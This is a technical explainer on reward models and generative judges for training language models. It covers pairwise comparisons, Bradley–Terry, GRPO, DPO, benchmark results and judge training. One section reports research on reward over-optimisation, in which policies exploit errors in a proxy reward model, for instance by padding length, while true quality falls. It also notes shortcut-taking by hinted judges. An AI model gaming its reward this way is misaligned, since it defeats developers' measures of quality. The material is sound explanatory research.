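# Generative reward models and pairwise comparison as a training signal for language models

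## How comparisons between answers become a training signal

A large language model is first trained to predict the next word across a vast body of text, which makes it fluent but not yet useful. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model at this stage. Given the start of a sentence about who was American president in 2006, the model supplies the right name and then continues into a gambling law, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Developers fix this with further training, much of which requires some measure of how good an answer is.

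A reward model, usually a language model itself, reads a prompt and an answer, or sometimes two answers, and returns a judgement. The training procedure then makes the model being trained, called the policy, more likely to produce answers that are judged well. A scalar reward model returns a single number from an output layer that developers add to an ordinary language model. A generative reward model, or judge for short, writes its judgement as text, often with reasons. Both kinds are usually trained on records of somebody comparing two answers to the same prompt and picking the better one.

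### Why people compare answers and do not grade them

In their statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe a typical record from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many models. A person asked who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source because the office-holder can change. The person preferred the second answer.

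That choice takes a few seconds, and the alternatives are harder. The person could have written an ideal answer for the policy to imitate, but good demonstrations are slow and expensive to produce, and for qualities such as tone or tact no single correct answer exists. Or the person could have graded each answer from 1 to 5, but grades need a standard that stays the same across prompts, graders and times of day. To choose the better of two answers, the person doesn't have to decide whether the Ramaphosa answer deserves a 4 because it is right or a 3 because the advice at the end is padding.

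According to Lambert, developers commonly train on relative rankings and keep any ratings they collect as side information. In some interfaces, annotators also mark how much better the winning answer is, on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers usually discard this and keep only which answer won. Meta used preference strength to train Llama 2's reward model, then dropped it for Llama 3 because the benefit shrank at larger scale.

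The method has a price. The winner of a comparison is only the better of two answers, and both may be wrong.

### From comparisons to scores

The standard pipeline, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three steps. Developers first train the language model on written demonstrations, so that it answers questions at all. They then sample several answers to each prompt, have people compare them, and fit a reward model to the results. Finally, the language model (now called the policy) writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy towards higher scores. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's early model of this kind, people ranked 4 to 9 answers per prompt, so each prompt gave 6 to 36 pairs.

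The second step has to turn choices into numbers. Nearly everyone does this with the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score $r$, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If answer A has a score of 2 and answer B has a score of 1, the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. Scores of 12 and 11 also give 73%, because the difference is still 1. Comparisons can determine only the differences between scores, so a score of 2 is meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers.

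Training runs the formula in reverse. For each recorded pair, the reward model scores the answer people chose and the answer they rejected, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})}}$$

In the example, the loss is 0.31 if people chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. The higher loss leads to a larger correction, which raises B's score and lowers A's. Over many thousands of pairs, the scores settle where they best predict people's choices.

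*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) spells out the assumptions behind the formula. Every answer has one fixed true value. Each annotator sees that value shifted by a personal bias and picks the answer that seems to have the higher value. The differences between these biases follow a logistic distribution, which is a bell-shaped curve. Under these assumptions, two people who disagree about an answer are seeing the same true value with different errors.

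Bradley–Terry scores work well on public leaderboards, where Sun and colleagues count 130 language models with an average of more than 26,000 matches each. In reward modelling, an answer typically appears in only one comparison, which is far too little to estimate its score from that comparison alone. The method still works because the reward model takes the text of an answer as input and learns a function from its features to a score. It can therefore score an answer nobody has ever compared, but it can also be badly wrong about answers unlike those in its training data.

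Sun and colleagues also argue that Bradley–Terry is convenient but not necessary, because a reward model only needs to rank answers correctly. This is exactly true for best-of-n, where a developer samples many answers and keeps the one with the highest score. It is less true for reinforcement learning, where the size of the gaps between scores also affects training.

### From scores to a changed policy

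A raw score is an awkward thing to train on. If every answer to an easy prompt scores about 9 and every answer to a hard one about 2, the algorithm should not conclude that the policy did well on the first and badly on the second. It needs to know which answers were good for that prompt. Older methods trained a second large model to predict the expected score. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without one. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them all, and each answer receives an advantage. The formula, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives it, is

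$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where $G$ is the number of answers in the group. Take four answers with rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 0. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation about 0.71, so the advantages are +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. The update makes every word of the first answer somewhat more likely and every word of the last somewhat less likely, and it leaves the middle two alone. A clipping rule caps how much any one batch can change the policy.

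Subtracting the mean fits Bradley–Terry scores well, because it removes the arbitrary constant. Dividing by the standard deviation is more debatable. Rewards of 1.02, 1.01, 1.01 and 1.00 produce the same four advantages as before, so a difference that may be noise in the reward model gets the same weight as a real one. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division. Lambert notes that this puts less weight on hard questions that only one or two of the sampled answers get right, which may be where the policy has most to learn.

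The other standard ingredient is a penalty for drifting. Developers keep a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, the reference model, and measure how far the policy has moved from it with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\text{KL} = \text{average over the policy's own answers of } \log \frac{\pi(\text{answer})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{answer})}$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability the policy assigns to an answer and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability the reference model assigns to it. The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probability to every answer. An answer that the policy has made ten times as likely contributes log 10, or about 2.3. Training maximises the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, where the developer chooses $\beta$. The penalty is largest when the policy starts producing text that the reference model would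 rarely produce, which is also the kind of text the reward model was trained on least.

*AgentMath* (2025) describes a GRPO run for mathematical reasoning that omits the penalty so that the policy can explore more freely. The risk of omitting it depends on the reward, because a policy has much less to exploit in a program that checks a final number than in a learned model of what people like.

### Training on preferences directly

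It is possible to skip the numbers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from the same objective, reward minus a KL penalty, and uses the fact that its best solution has a known form: the reference model's probabilities, each multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled to sum to one. Turned around, this expresses the reward of an answer through the policy itself, as $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt. In the Bradley–Terry formula only differences count, so the constant cancels. What remains is a loss that needs no separate reward model:

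$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi(\text{chosen})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{chosen})} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(\text{rejected})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{rejected})} \right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as before, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The loss falls as the policy raises the chosen answer's probability, relative to the reference model, by more than it raises the rejected answer's.

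The original DPO learns from a fixed collection of pairs, which other models or earlier versions of the policy may have written, so the policy gets no feedback on its current mistakes. Online DPO provides that feedback. In the version that the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes, the current policy writes two answers, a language model picks the better one, the loss above updates the policy, and the cycle repeats with new answers. This method is the most natural fit for a judge that compares answers, because it only requires a verdict on which answer is better. GRPO requires a number for every answer, so someone has to decide how to convert the judge's verdicts into numbers.

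### Judges that write

A generative judge is a language model that receives instructions on how to judge, the user's question and usually two answers, much as a human annotator would. Lambert reproduces a well-known prompt from MT-Bench, a test of chat models. It tells the judge to compare the answers on points such as accuracy and depth, to disregard their order and length, to explain itself briefly, and to end with a verdict for A, for B or for a tie in a fixed format that a program can read. For the question "Can I freeze cooked rice?", the output might look like this (the example is invented):

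> Both answers are right that cooked rice freezes well. Answer A recommends leaving the rice on the counter overnight before freezing it, which risks food poisoning. Answer B recommends cooling it quickly and freezing it the same day, and explains how to reheat it. Answer A is friendlier, but its safety error matters more. Verdict: B.

The form of a reward model's output and the number of answers it reads at once are separate design choices. The output can be a number from an added layer or generated text. A pointwise judge reads one answer, while a pairwise judge reads two and chooses between them. People often confuse the two choices because the ordinary scalar reward model learns from pairs but is pointwise in use, scoring each answer without seeing any other. A generative judge can also be pointwise, for example if it is told to read one answer and write "7 out of 10". A developer could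 also build a model that reads two answers together and returns a single number for how likely the first is to win. So "generative" does not imply "pairwise", and a result about one should not count as evidence about the other. Generative judges also differ in whether they write reasons before the verdict, which greatly affects how much compute they use and how reliable they are.

### When the reward rises and quality does not

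Any reward model only approximates what people want, and reinforcement learning readily exploits its errors. This leads to over-optimisation, where the training reward keeps rising while quality, by some independent measure, stalls or falls. Unlike an ordinary overfitted model, which does well on examples it has seen and badly on new ones, an over-optimised policy also earns high rewards on new prompts, but those rewards are no longer a reliable measure of quality.

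The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Until then, the obstacle was the enormous number of human judgements needed to track true quality throughout a training run. They replaced the human judges with a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. This gold evaluator labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. They used those labels to train smaller scalar reward models, the proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against a proxy, by best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and used the gold scores during optimisation only to measure quality.

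The proxy score went up and kept going up. The gold score rose with it for a while, reached a peak and then declined. Plotted against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed two simple curves:

$$\text{best-of-n:} \quad R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$
$$\text{reinforcement learning:} \quad R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

This $\beta$ is a fitted constant unrelated to the KL penalty. Roughly, $\alpha$ describes how much each step away from the start helps at first, and $\beta$ describes how quickly the help turns into harm. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, half the distance at which it falls back to zero. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, then found that it held up to n = 60,000.

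Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the gold score to the policy producing answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. Suppose longer answers were better throughout the training data. The proxy learns to reward length, so the policy writes longer and longer answers, and the proxy keeps rewarding the extra length after it stops helping. Gao and colleagues also show that simple noise cannot explain why the gold score falls instead of just levelling off. If the proxy were the gold score plus well-behaved random error, some of the optimization would go into the error, but the gold score would still rise slowly.

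Gao and colleagues also found that larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so they held up longer. Training on more comparisons helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 the proxies learned almost nothing. A larger policy did not exploit the proxy any more than a smaller one, although they tried only two sizes. Most unexpectedly, the gold score at a given KL divergence was the same with or without a KL penalty, so in effect the penalty only stopped the run earlier. Lambert writes in his textbook that the penalty also reduces over-optimisation at the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues' data suggest otherwise, but they warn that their finding may depend heavily on their settings.

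The experiment used a reward model as the ground truth, so it could not measure any gap between what annotators pick and what people actually want. Gao and colleagues also judged the policies of 2022 too weak to manipulate a proxy on purpose, and they cautioned against extending the curves to systems that could. Every proxy was a scalar model; experiments with generative judges came later. Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fit DPO and related methods well, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score.

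Gao and colleagues left one thing loose: they saw that more comparison data helped but found no clean rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. With $M$ comparisons and a permitted KL divergence of $K$, the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

Either the KL allowance or the amount of comparison data limits how much the policy can improve, whichever is more restrictive. If the allowance is too tight for the data, the policy cannot move far enough to make full use of the reward model. If it is too generous, the policy moves further than the comparisons can guide it, and over-optimisation begins. The allowance should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Each doubling justifies only about 0.7 more units of KL divergence, whether it starts from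 a thousand comparisons or a million.

They derive this from a simplified model in which the true rewards of answers are independent draws from a normal distribution, then test the part about data in an updated version of the 2022 design. A 70-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold evaluator, the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and the number of comparisons ranged from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, against 57% for a straight line in $M$. The finding that returns diminish steeply looks secure, but the exact shape of the curve is less certain. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0% in the same test and did very slightly better than the square root when the labels contained noise, although the square root fit better for the larger proxies with clean labels.

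The formula describes the height of the peak but not the decline after it. Aouad and colleagues also trained no policies and used no human preferences. They selected or reweighted answers that a fixed model had already written. This matters because the 2022 experiments found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same change in quality. A developer can follow the new result in allowing more KL divergence when there are more comparisons, but still has to find the actual amount by measuring.

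## Choosing what the judge outputs: a score, a verdict or a reasoned verdict

A reward model can return a score, a bare verdict or a verdict with reasons. The choice affects which mistakes the model catches, and it can change the compute needed for a judgement several hundredfold.

### How each form reaches its result

*Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) includes a school maths problem that clearly shows how these forms of output differ. Tim cancels a $60 cable package and subscribes to Netflix for $10, plus Hulu and Disney Plus, which cost $10 each with 20% off for buying both. He saves $34, but a language model missed the word "each", priced Hulu and Disney Plus at $8 together and answered $42.

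A scalar reward model reads the question and the answer in a single pass. By the last token, the network has turned the text into a long list of numbers, $h$, and the output layer takes a weighted sum of them:

$$r = w \cdot h$$

Training sets the weights $w$ and usually adjusts the rest of the network too. Zhang and colleagues' scalar verifier also maps the result to a number between 0 and 1, which can be read as the probability that the solution is correct. It returned 0.999 for the $42 answer.

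An answer-only judge needs no extra layer. A language model already assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the judge uses those probabilities. The prompt contains the question, the answer and the line "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and the reward is

$$r = P(\text{Yes} \mid \text{question, answer})$$

Training uses the ordinary next-token loss, with the right label as the next token. The probability of "Yes" gives more information than the word alone, because two answers may both get a "Yes", one at 0.95 and the other at 0.6. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) applies this idea in reinforcement learning. The judge also sees a reference answer, and its confidence serves as the reward without any written reasons.

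The pairwise version puts both answers in the prompt and reads the probability of "A". Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, show how to turn this back into a difference between Bradley–Terry scores:

$$r_A - r_B = \log \frac{P(A)}{1 - P(A)}$$

The judge's training doesn't force its probabilities to fit one consistent set of scores. Mahan and colleagues consider this an advantage because the judge can represent preferences that the Bradley–Terry model rules out.

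A reasoning judge writes a critique $v$ first, and the critique becomes part of the text on which the verdict depends. On the cable problem, Zhang and colleagues' judge worked through the solution line by line and found that the bundle should cost $16. A second run could produce a different critique, so they sampled $K = 32$ of them and averaged:

$$r = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} P(\text{Yes} \mid \text{question, answer}, v_i)$$

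The average was 0.0015. On a harder algebra problem with an error in the fractions, it was 0.438, against 0.827 from the scalar verifier. The 0.438 is correctly below one half, but only slightly, and the researchers picked these examples to illustrate the method.

Some designs combine written reasoning with a score. Ankner and colleagues (2024) had a model write a critique and then fed it to a scalar output layer. This keeps the fine-grained score, but Zhang and colleagues object that the separate layer prevents the model from learning to solve and to check problems with one training objective. In their experiments, training a model to solve problems also made it better at checking them, as long as the training mix did not contain too many solutions.

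Another hybrid uses the slow judge only for hard cases. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, built both modes into one model. It first gives a verdict without reasoning and measures the gap between the probabilities of "A" and "B". It also measures how much probability goes to irrelevant tokens, which is another sign of uncertainty. If both measures indicate low confidence, the program appends the word "tie" to the prompt, and the model reasons before giving a new verdict. Xu and colleagues (2026) instead use a small reward model for clear cases and pass uncertain ones to DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model.

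### What the 2024 papers claimed

Zhang and colleagues trained their verifiers on grade-school maths and tested them with best-of-n. On abstract algebra, accuracy was 37.9% with no verifier, 50.0% with the scalar verifier and 53.5% with the reasoning judge, so reasoning contributed 3.5 points of the headline 15.6-point gain. The reasoning judge's margin over the scalar verifier was 3.1 points on college maths and only 0.5 on elementary maths. The answer-only judge did about as well as the scalar verifier or slightly better, which suggests that the benefit comes from the reasoning and not from replacing a number with a word.

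They also report that on competition problems the reasoning judge matched the scalar verifier's best-of-32 result with 6.4 times fewer solutions, or about five. But the judge writes 32 critiques of each solution, 160 in total, so checking takes far more computation.

Mahan and colleagues tested judges on preferences between answers to general requests. They trained every form of judge on the same data, starting from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. On new pairs from the training distribution, the scalar, answer-only and best reasoning judges all scored around 73–74%. On RewardBench, a collection of test pairs from other sources, the reasoning judge scored 81.9% and the answer-only judge 78.9%, and both beat the scalar model.

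That lead depends on voting. The reasoning judge's score came from a majority vote over 32 verdicts, and Mahan and colleagues credit voting with 3.8 points on RewardBench. Without voting, the judge would score about 78%, no better than the answer-only judge.

Their second experiment gives stronger support for reasoning. After training on maths, code and logic, the scalar model scored about 94% on similar pairs and the reasoning judge 90.2%. On RewardBench's reasoning questions, however, the reasoning judge scored 87.2%, the answer-only judge 70.8% and the scalar model below chance. The scalar model had apparently learned features of its training set that did not carry over.

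Later judges reason at greater length. *Think-RM* criticises earlier judges for shallow reasoning, and projects such as J1 and DeepSeek-GRM used reinforcement learning to improve their judges' reasoning. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares answer-only and reasoning judges by the policies they train, which is a much more demanding test than comparing them on labelled pairs.

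### Why the benchmarks disagree

*Think Twice* (Jiao, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge that reads the answers twice. In the first turn, it picks the most important criteria from a list of nine (2.5 on average) and notes possible problems. In the second, it rereads the answers with those problems in mind and gives a verdict. In the paper's comparison, INF-ORM, a scalar model with 70 billion parameters, leads on RewardBench with 95.1%, while the two-turn judge, with 14 billion parameters, scores 92.1%. On a newer test, RM-Bench, the judge scores 85.9% and INF-ORM only 70.9%. Wu and colleagues list INF-ORM at 73.8% on RM-Bench, still below the two-turn judge.

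Much of the reversal comes from how the two benchmarks are built. In RewardBench's maths section, the preferred answer often puts its result in a formatted box and the rejected one does not, so a model can pick the winner without checking any maths. In RM-Bench's chat section, both answers come from the same strong model, and the worse one contains an inserted error that can be as small as one word. RM-Bench also varies length and formatting, and in its hard cases the worse answer looks more impressive. A high score on RewardBench is therefore weak evidence that a judge can find a subtle mistake.

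*RMB*, which Jiao and colleagues also used, has a different limitation: GPT-4 produced its labels, and human annotators agreed with them only 75–78% of the time. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) introduced the benchmark, which covers 49 kinds of real request, and found that a GPT-4o judge with no further training ranked first. Part of its lead may reflect preferences that GPT-4o shares with GPT-4, a closely related model.

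### Separating reasoning from data and base model

A 14-billion-parameter reasoning judge and a 70-billion-parameter scalar model differ in much more than form. The closest thing to a controlled comparison is Wu and colleagues' set of judges built on Qwen3-8B:

| Form | Training examples | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Scalar (Skywork-Reward-V2) | 20 million | 93.7 | 82.6 | 73.4 | 83.2 |
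| Answer-only | 20,000 | 87.5 | 80.3 | 65.1 | 77.6 |
| Reasoning | 20,000 | 91.9 | 88.2 | 72.4 | 84.2 |
| Fast-slow hybrid | 20,000 | 92.0 | 87.9 | 73.0 | 84.3 |

A reasoning judge that wasn't first trained to give quick verdicts averaged 80.6, about 3 points above a judge trained only to give them. The gain was largest, at about 6 points, on JudgeBench, which tests judges on finding the correct answer to difficult questions in general knowledge, logic, maths and coding. There was no gain on RewardBench. A reasoning judge trained in both stages, quick verdicts first, averaged 6.6 points above the answer-only result, but the 3-point gain is the fairer estimate of what reasoning adds because it leaves out the extra stage of training.

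The scalar model's average is within a point of the reasoning judge's, but it was trained on a thousand times as much data. Jiao and colleagues' view that scalar models reach a ceiling on hard reasoning therefore needs qualifying, because scalar models can score higher than INF-ORM's 70.9%. Reasoning seems most valuable to a developer who has a capable base model and few labels.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) also compares scalar models with generative judges, which write a critique and then a score, using more than 40,000 human-labelled pairs. The best scalar models scored 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, and the best generative judges scored 84.2% and 75.1%. Averaging 32 scores raised the generative results to 85.5% and 78.6%. The overall difference is small, but the differences on individual subjects are large. Among models trained on the multilingual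 part of the data, with one critique per judgement, the generative judge led on RM-Bench's maths questions by 91.9% to 82.4% and on code by 74.7% to 66.8%, but the scalar model led on chat by 86.2% to 77.2%.

The maths result is harder to interpret because the two kinds of judge started from different base models. The scalar models started from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Wang and colleagues tried and failed to build the generative judge from it too, so they used a related 49-billion-parameter model that already reasoned before answering. Some of the advantage in maths may have come from that model. Better data had a larger effect than the change from a scalar to a generative judge. Scalar models with the same 70-billion-parameter base scored at most 77.3% on RM-Bench when trained on older public datasets, about 5 points less than with the new data.

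Huang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Long-form RewardBench*, tested judges on answers that averaged about 3,000 tokens. A 3-billion-parameter scalar model came first with 74.9%, effectively tied with GPT-4.1 at 74.6% and Claude Opus 4 at 74.4%. The small model ranked first because of one category, open-ended question answering, where it scored 87.5% and most of its rivals scored 50–60%. On maths reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 90.2%, well above any scalar model. GPT-4.1 scored only 78.4% on the same questions, slightly below the small scalar model's 78.7%, so the advantage is not shared by all generative judges, although Huang and colleagues present it as a general strength.

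They then trained scalar models and generative judges on the same pairs, sorted by length. Scalar models performed about equally well whichever length they trained on, while generative judges did better after training on longer answers. The generative judges also depended heavily on the base model, with Qwen far ahead of Llama. This limits how far Mahan and colleagues' result generalises, because a scalar model can still carry over better to new lengths even if reasoning can carry over better to new kinds of problem.

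### Verdicts, marks and unusable output

On the same benchmark, GPT-4.1 scored 74.6% when it chose the best answer from a set, but only 53.1% when it marked each answer separately. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 73.6% to 40.8%. The judges often gave the same mark to a better and a worse answer, which the benchmark counts as an error. In training, tied marks give the policy no information about which answer to favour. Using token probabilities or averaging several marks gives finer scores, but averaging requires more judgements.

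Smaller judges trained to compare pairs did badly on other tasks. Skywork-Critic 8B gave unusable output in 69% of cases when choosing from four answers and in 74% when grading them one at a time. Even on pairs, a reasoning judge can fail to reach a verdict, whereas a scalar model always returns a number, even if it is a poor one. Wu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model often reached no verdict on JudgeBench when it was trained to reason without first being trained to give quick verdicts. Its accuracy there was 55%, compared with 69% when it had both stages of training.

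### What a judgement costs

A scalar model uses about as much compute as a language model generating one token. A reasoning judge generates hundreds of tokens, so Wang and colleagues estimate that it uses more than 100 times as much compute per judgement. With 32 votes, it uses more than 3,000 times as much.

Jiao and colleagues timed the models on two H100 processors. INF-ORM took 0.25 seconds per case, and a 7-billion-parameter scalar model took 0.015 seconds. Their own two-turn judges took 9.5 seconds with 8 billion parameters and 15.9 seconds with 14 billion. A training step with 64 prompts and eight answers to each requires 256 comparisons if every answer appears in one comparison. Run one after another, these would take the 14-billion-parameter judge 68 minutes and INF-ORM about one minute. Real systems process many cases at once, but the difference in workload remains.

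The share of compute used for judging depends on how much text the policy generates. If the judge is as large as the policy, assesses each answer once and writes a critique as long as the answer, judging takes roughly as much compute as generating the answers. With 32 critiques per answer, it takes about 32 times as much. Wang and colleagues conclude that generative judges are much less practical for reinforcement learning and better suited to small evaluations. Jiao and colleagues reply that modern training systems can judge one batch while the policy works on another, and that a noisy reward may do more harm than a slow one. Overlapping the work hides the delay but does not reduce the compute required.

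The fast-slow hybrid saves only part of the computation that reasoning requires. Wu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model takes 0.12 seconds to give a quick verdict and about 26 seconds to give a reasoned one. The hybrid averages 19 seconds because it sends about 60% of cases to the slow mode, including most of the long ones. On JudgeBench, it saves only 6% of the tokens.

The better argument for the hybrid is accuracy. Reasoning corrected the quick verdict in 26% of JudgeBench cases, but in another 18% it replaced a correct verdict with a wrong one. A router that always picked the correct verdict when the two differed would score 90% on JudgeBench, compared with 73% for the actual hybrid. Jiao and colleagues also found that their judge's accuracy peaked at two turns of reasoning and fell with a third and a fourth.

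### Whether newer models judge better

Using the latest model as the judge does not always avoid the choice, because a new model can be much better at judging one kind of answer and no better at judging another. On *Long-form RewardBench*, GPT-4.1 scored almost 14 points higher than GPT-4o, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.2%, against 69.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On another benchmark, RewardBench 2, Claude 3.7 Sonnet led Claude 3.5 Sonnet by more than 10 points.

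*Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared ten scalar reward models on the cases where they disagreed most, with Claude Sonnet 4 deciding which was right. The original Skywork model built on Llama 3.1 8B agreed with Claude in 44% of its cases. Its successor on the same base agreed in 25% and came last, although it beats the original on RewardBench 2. The 25% is not the model's general accuracy, because the method selects extreme disagreements. A different adjudicator might also have ruled differently. Weakness on these cases still matters, because over-optimisation can start from such errors.

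### Matching the form to the task

For chat, tone and general helpfulness, a scalar model is a sensible first choice if the developer has plenty of good comparisons. It needs little enough compute to score every answer in a large run, gives graded scores and did well in Wang and colleagues' chat tests. The main risk is that it learns a shortcut from the training data, so the developer should test it on pairs where the worse answer is longer and better formatted.

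A reasoning judge suits maths, code and logic, because one wrong line can spoil an otherwise convincing answer. The case for using one is strongest when labels are scarce, the base model already reasons well and the number of judgements is modest. If a trustworthy reference answer exists, an answer-only judge that compares the response with it may be enough, because the comparison takes much less reasoning than judging the response alone.

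An answer-only judge also suits online DPO on a tight budget. For a mixture of easy and hard requests, a hybrid judge is worth trying if the developer first measures how many cases it sends to the slow mode. Wu and colleagues' router sent 60% of cases to the slow mode, which still takes most of the compute needed to use that mode for every case.

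## Training the judge with reinforcement learning

A comparison label records which answer won but not why. That is enough to train a scalar model, which is fit directly to the labels and has no reasoning to improve. The same is largely true of a judge that outputs only a verdict. But a reasoning judge writes hundreds of tokens before its verdict, and the dataset contains no examples of correct reasoning for it to copy.

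Reinforcement learning avoids this problem. The judge assesses the same pair several times, and a program compares each verdict with the label. Training then makes the text that led to correct verdicts more likely and the text that led to wrong ones less likely. Developers train models to solve maths problems in the same way, by checking only the final answer. As long as someone has supplied a label, a program can check the verdict even when the answers being judged are poems or advice that no program could check.

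The judge is usually trained with GRPO. Suppose it assesses one pair eight times and is right six times. With a reward of 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right verdict gets an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. If all eight verdicts are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero, so the judge learns only from pairs it gets right some of the time.

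### From labelled pairs to a trained judge

*Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Alibaba researchers trained a model to judge stories, following the usual steps. Professional screenwriters compared more than 4,000 pairs of story continuations and recorded only which one was better. Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote an analysis and a verdict for each pair, once in each order. The researchers kept an analysis only if both verdicts matched the screenwriters' choice, which left about 1,400. Their own model, from the Qwen2.5 family, first learned to imitate these analyses through ordinary next-token training.

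The GRPO stage used the pairs that Gemini had got wrong or had judged differently in the two orders, along with extra pairs on which several strong models agreed. This division is sensible because the judge can imitate the teacher where the teacher can explain the right verdict, and on the rest it has to learn to reach the label without an explanation to copy. The finished 32-billion-parameter judge agreed with the screenwriters on 68.3% of 500 test pairs, against 60.0% for Gemini. A scalar model built on the same base scored 54.1%, which is close to the 50% expected by chance, so the gap between it and the judge may be due as much to a weak baseline as to a strong judge.

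Labels don't have to come from people. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang et al., 2025) used 22,000 pairs of responses in which the better one was known by construction. For 17,000 real chat requests, a model produced the worse response by slightly altering the request and answering the altered version, so the response was fluent but addressed the wrong question. For 5,000 maths problems, the worse response had a wrong result. This avoids the cost of human labelling, but the judge is trained on only two kinds of flaw.

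The length of the reasoning that a judge learns to imitate also matters. For *Think-RM*, a larger reasoning model wrote ten judgements of each pair, and the developers kept the longest one that reached the right verdict. Judges that imitated the longest reasoning beat those that imitated the shortest on every benchmark. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, also found that longer reasoning worked better for 8-billion-parameter judges that imitated OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Judges that wrote an average of 43, 200 and 982 tokens of reasoning had agreement scores of 0.80, 0.86 and 0.89 with the larger model, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

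For some pairs, repeated sampling never produces a correct verdict for the model to imitate. One remedy is to tell the model which answer won before it writes its critique. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues at DeepSeek, 2025) reports that critiques written with this hint sometimes took shortcuts, especially on reasoning tasks. The hint lets the model give the right verdict without working out which answer is better. Leaving out the critiques written without a hint hurt the judge more than leaving out the hinted ones.

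### Rewards for verdicts and scores

For a pairwise judge, Liu and colleagues at Meta use about the simplest possible reward:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the verdict matches the label} \\ 0 & \text{if it does not} \\ -1 & \text{if the program cannot read a verdict} \end{cases}$$

For a pointwise judge that gives scores from 0 to 9, a near miss should earn more than a wild one. If $s$ is the label and $\hat{s}$ is the judge's score, the reward is

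$$r = 1 - \frac{(\hat{s} - s)^2}{81}$$

where 81 is the largest possible squared error. An unreadable score again earns −1. If the label is 7, a score of 7 earns 1, a 6 earns 0.99, a 4 earns 0.89 and a 0 earns 0.40.

These small differences can matter because GRPO rescales them. Four judgements of 7, 6, 6 and 4 get advantages of about +0.8, +0.5, +0.5 and −1.7, so the near misses count almost as successes and the 4 counts as a clear failure. If an unreadable output replaces the 4, the advantages become +0.59, +0.57, +0.57 and −1.73. The exact score then has almost no edge over the near misses, and the judge learns little from the group except to write something readable.

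The results of the Meta experiments fit that arithmetic. After the imitation stage, 5% to 10% of the judges' outputs were malformed, for example because they repeated themselves or never stopped. GRPO reduced this to less than 1%, and the researchers attribute most of GRPO's improvement to this reduction.

In one version of *Think-RM*, the judge compares two responses on a six-step scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". It receives a reward of 1 for choosing the correct step, 0.5 for choosing the right winner but the wrong strength of preference, and 0 for choosing the wrong winner.

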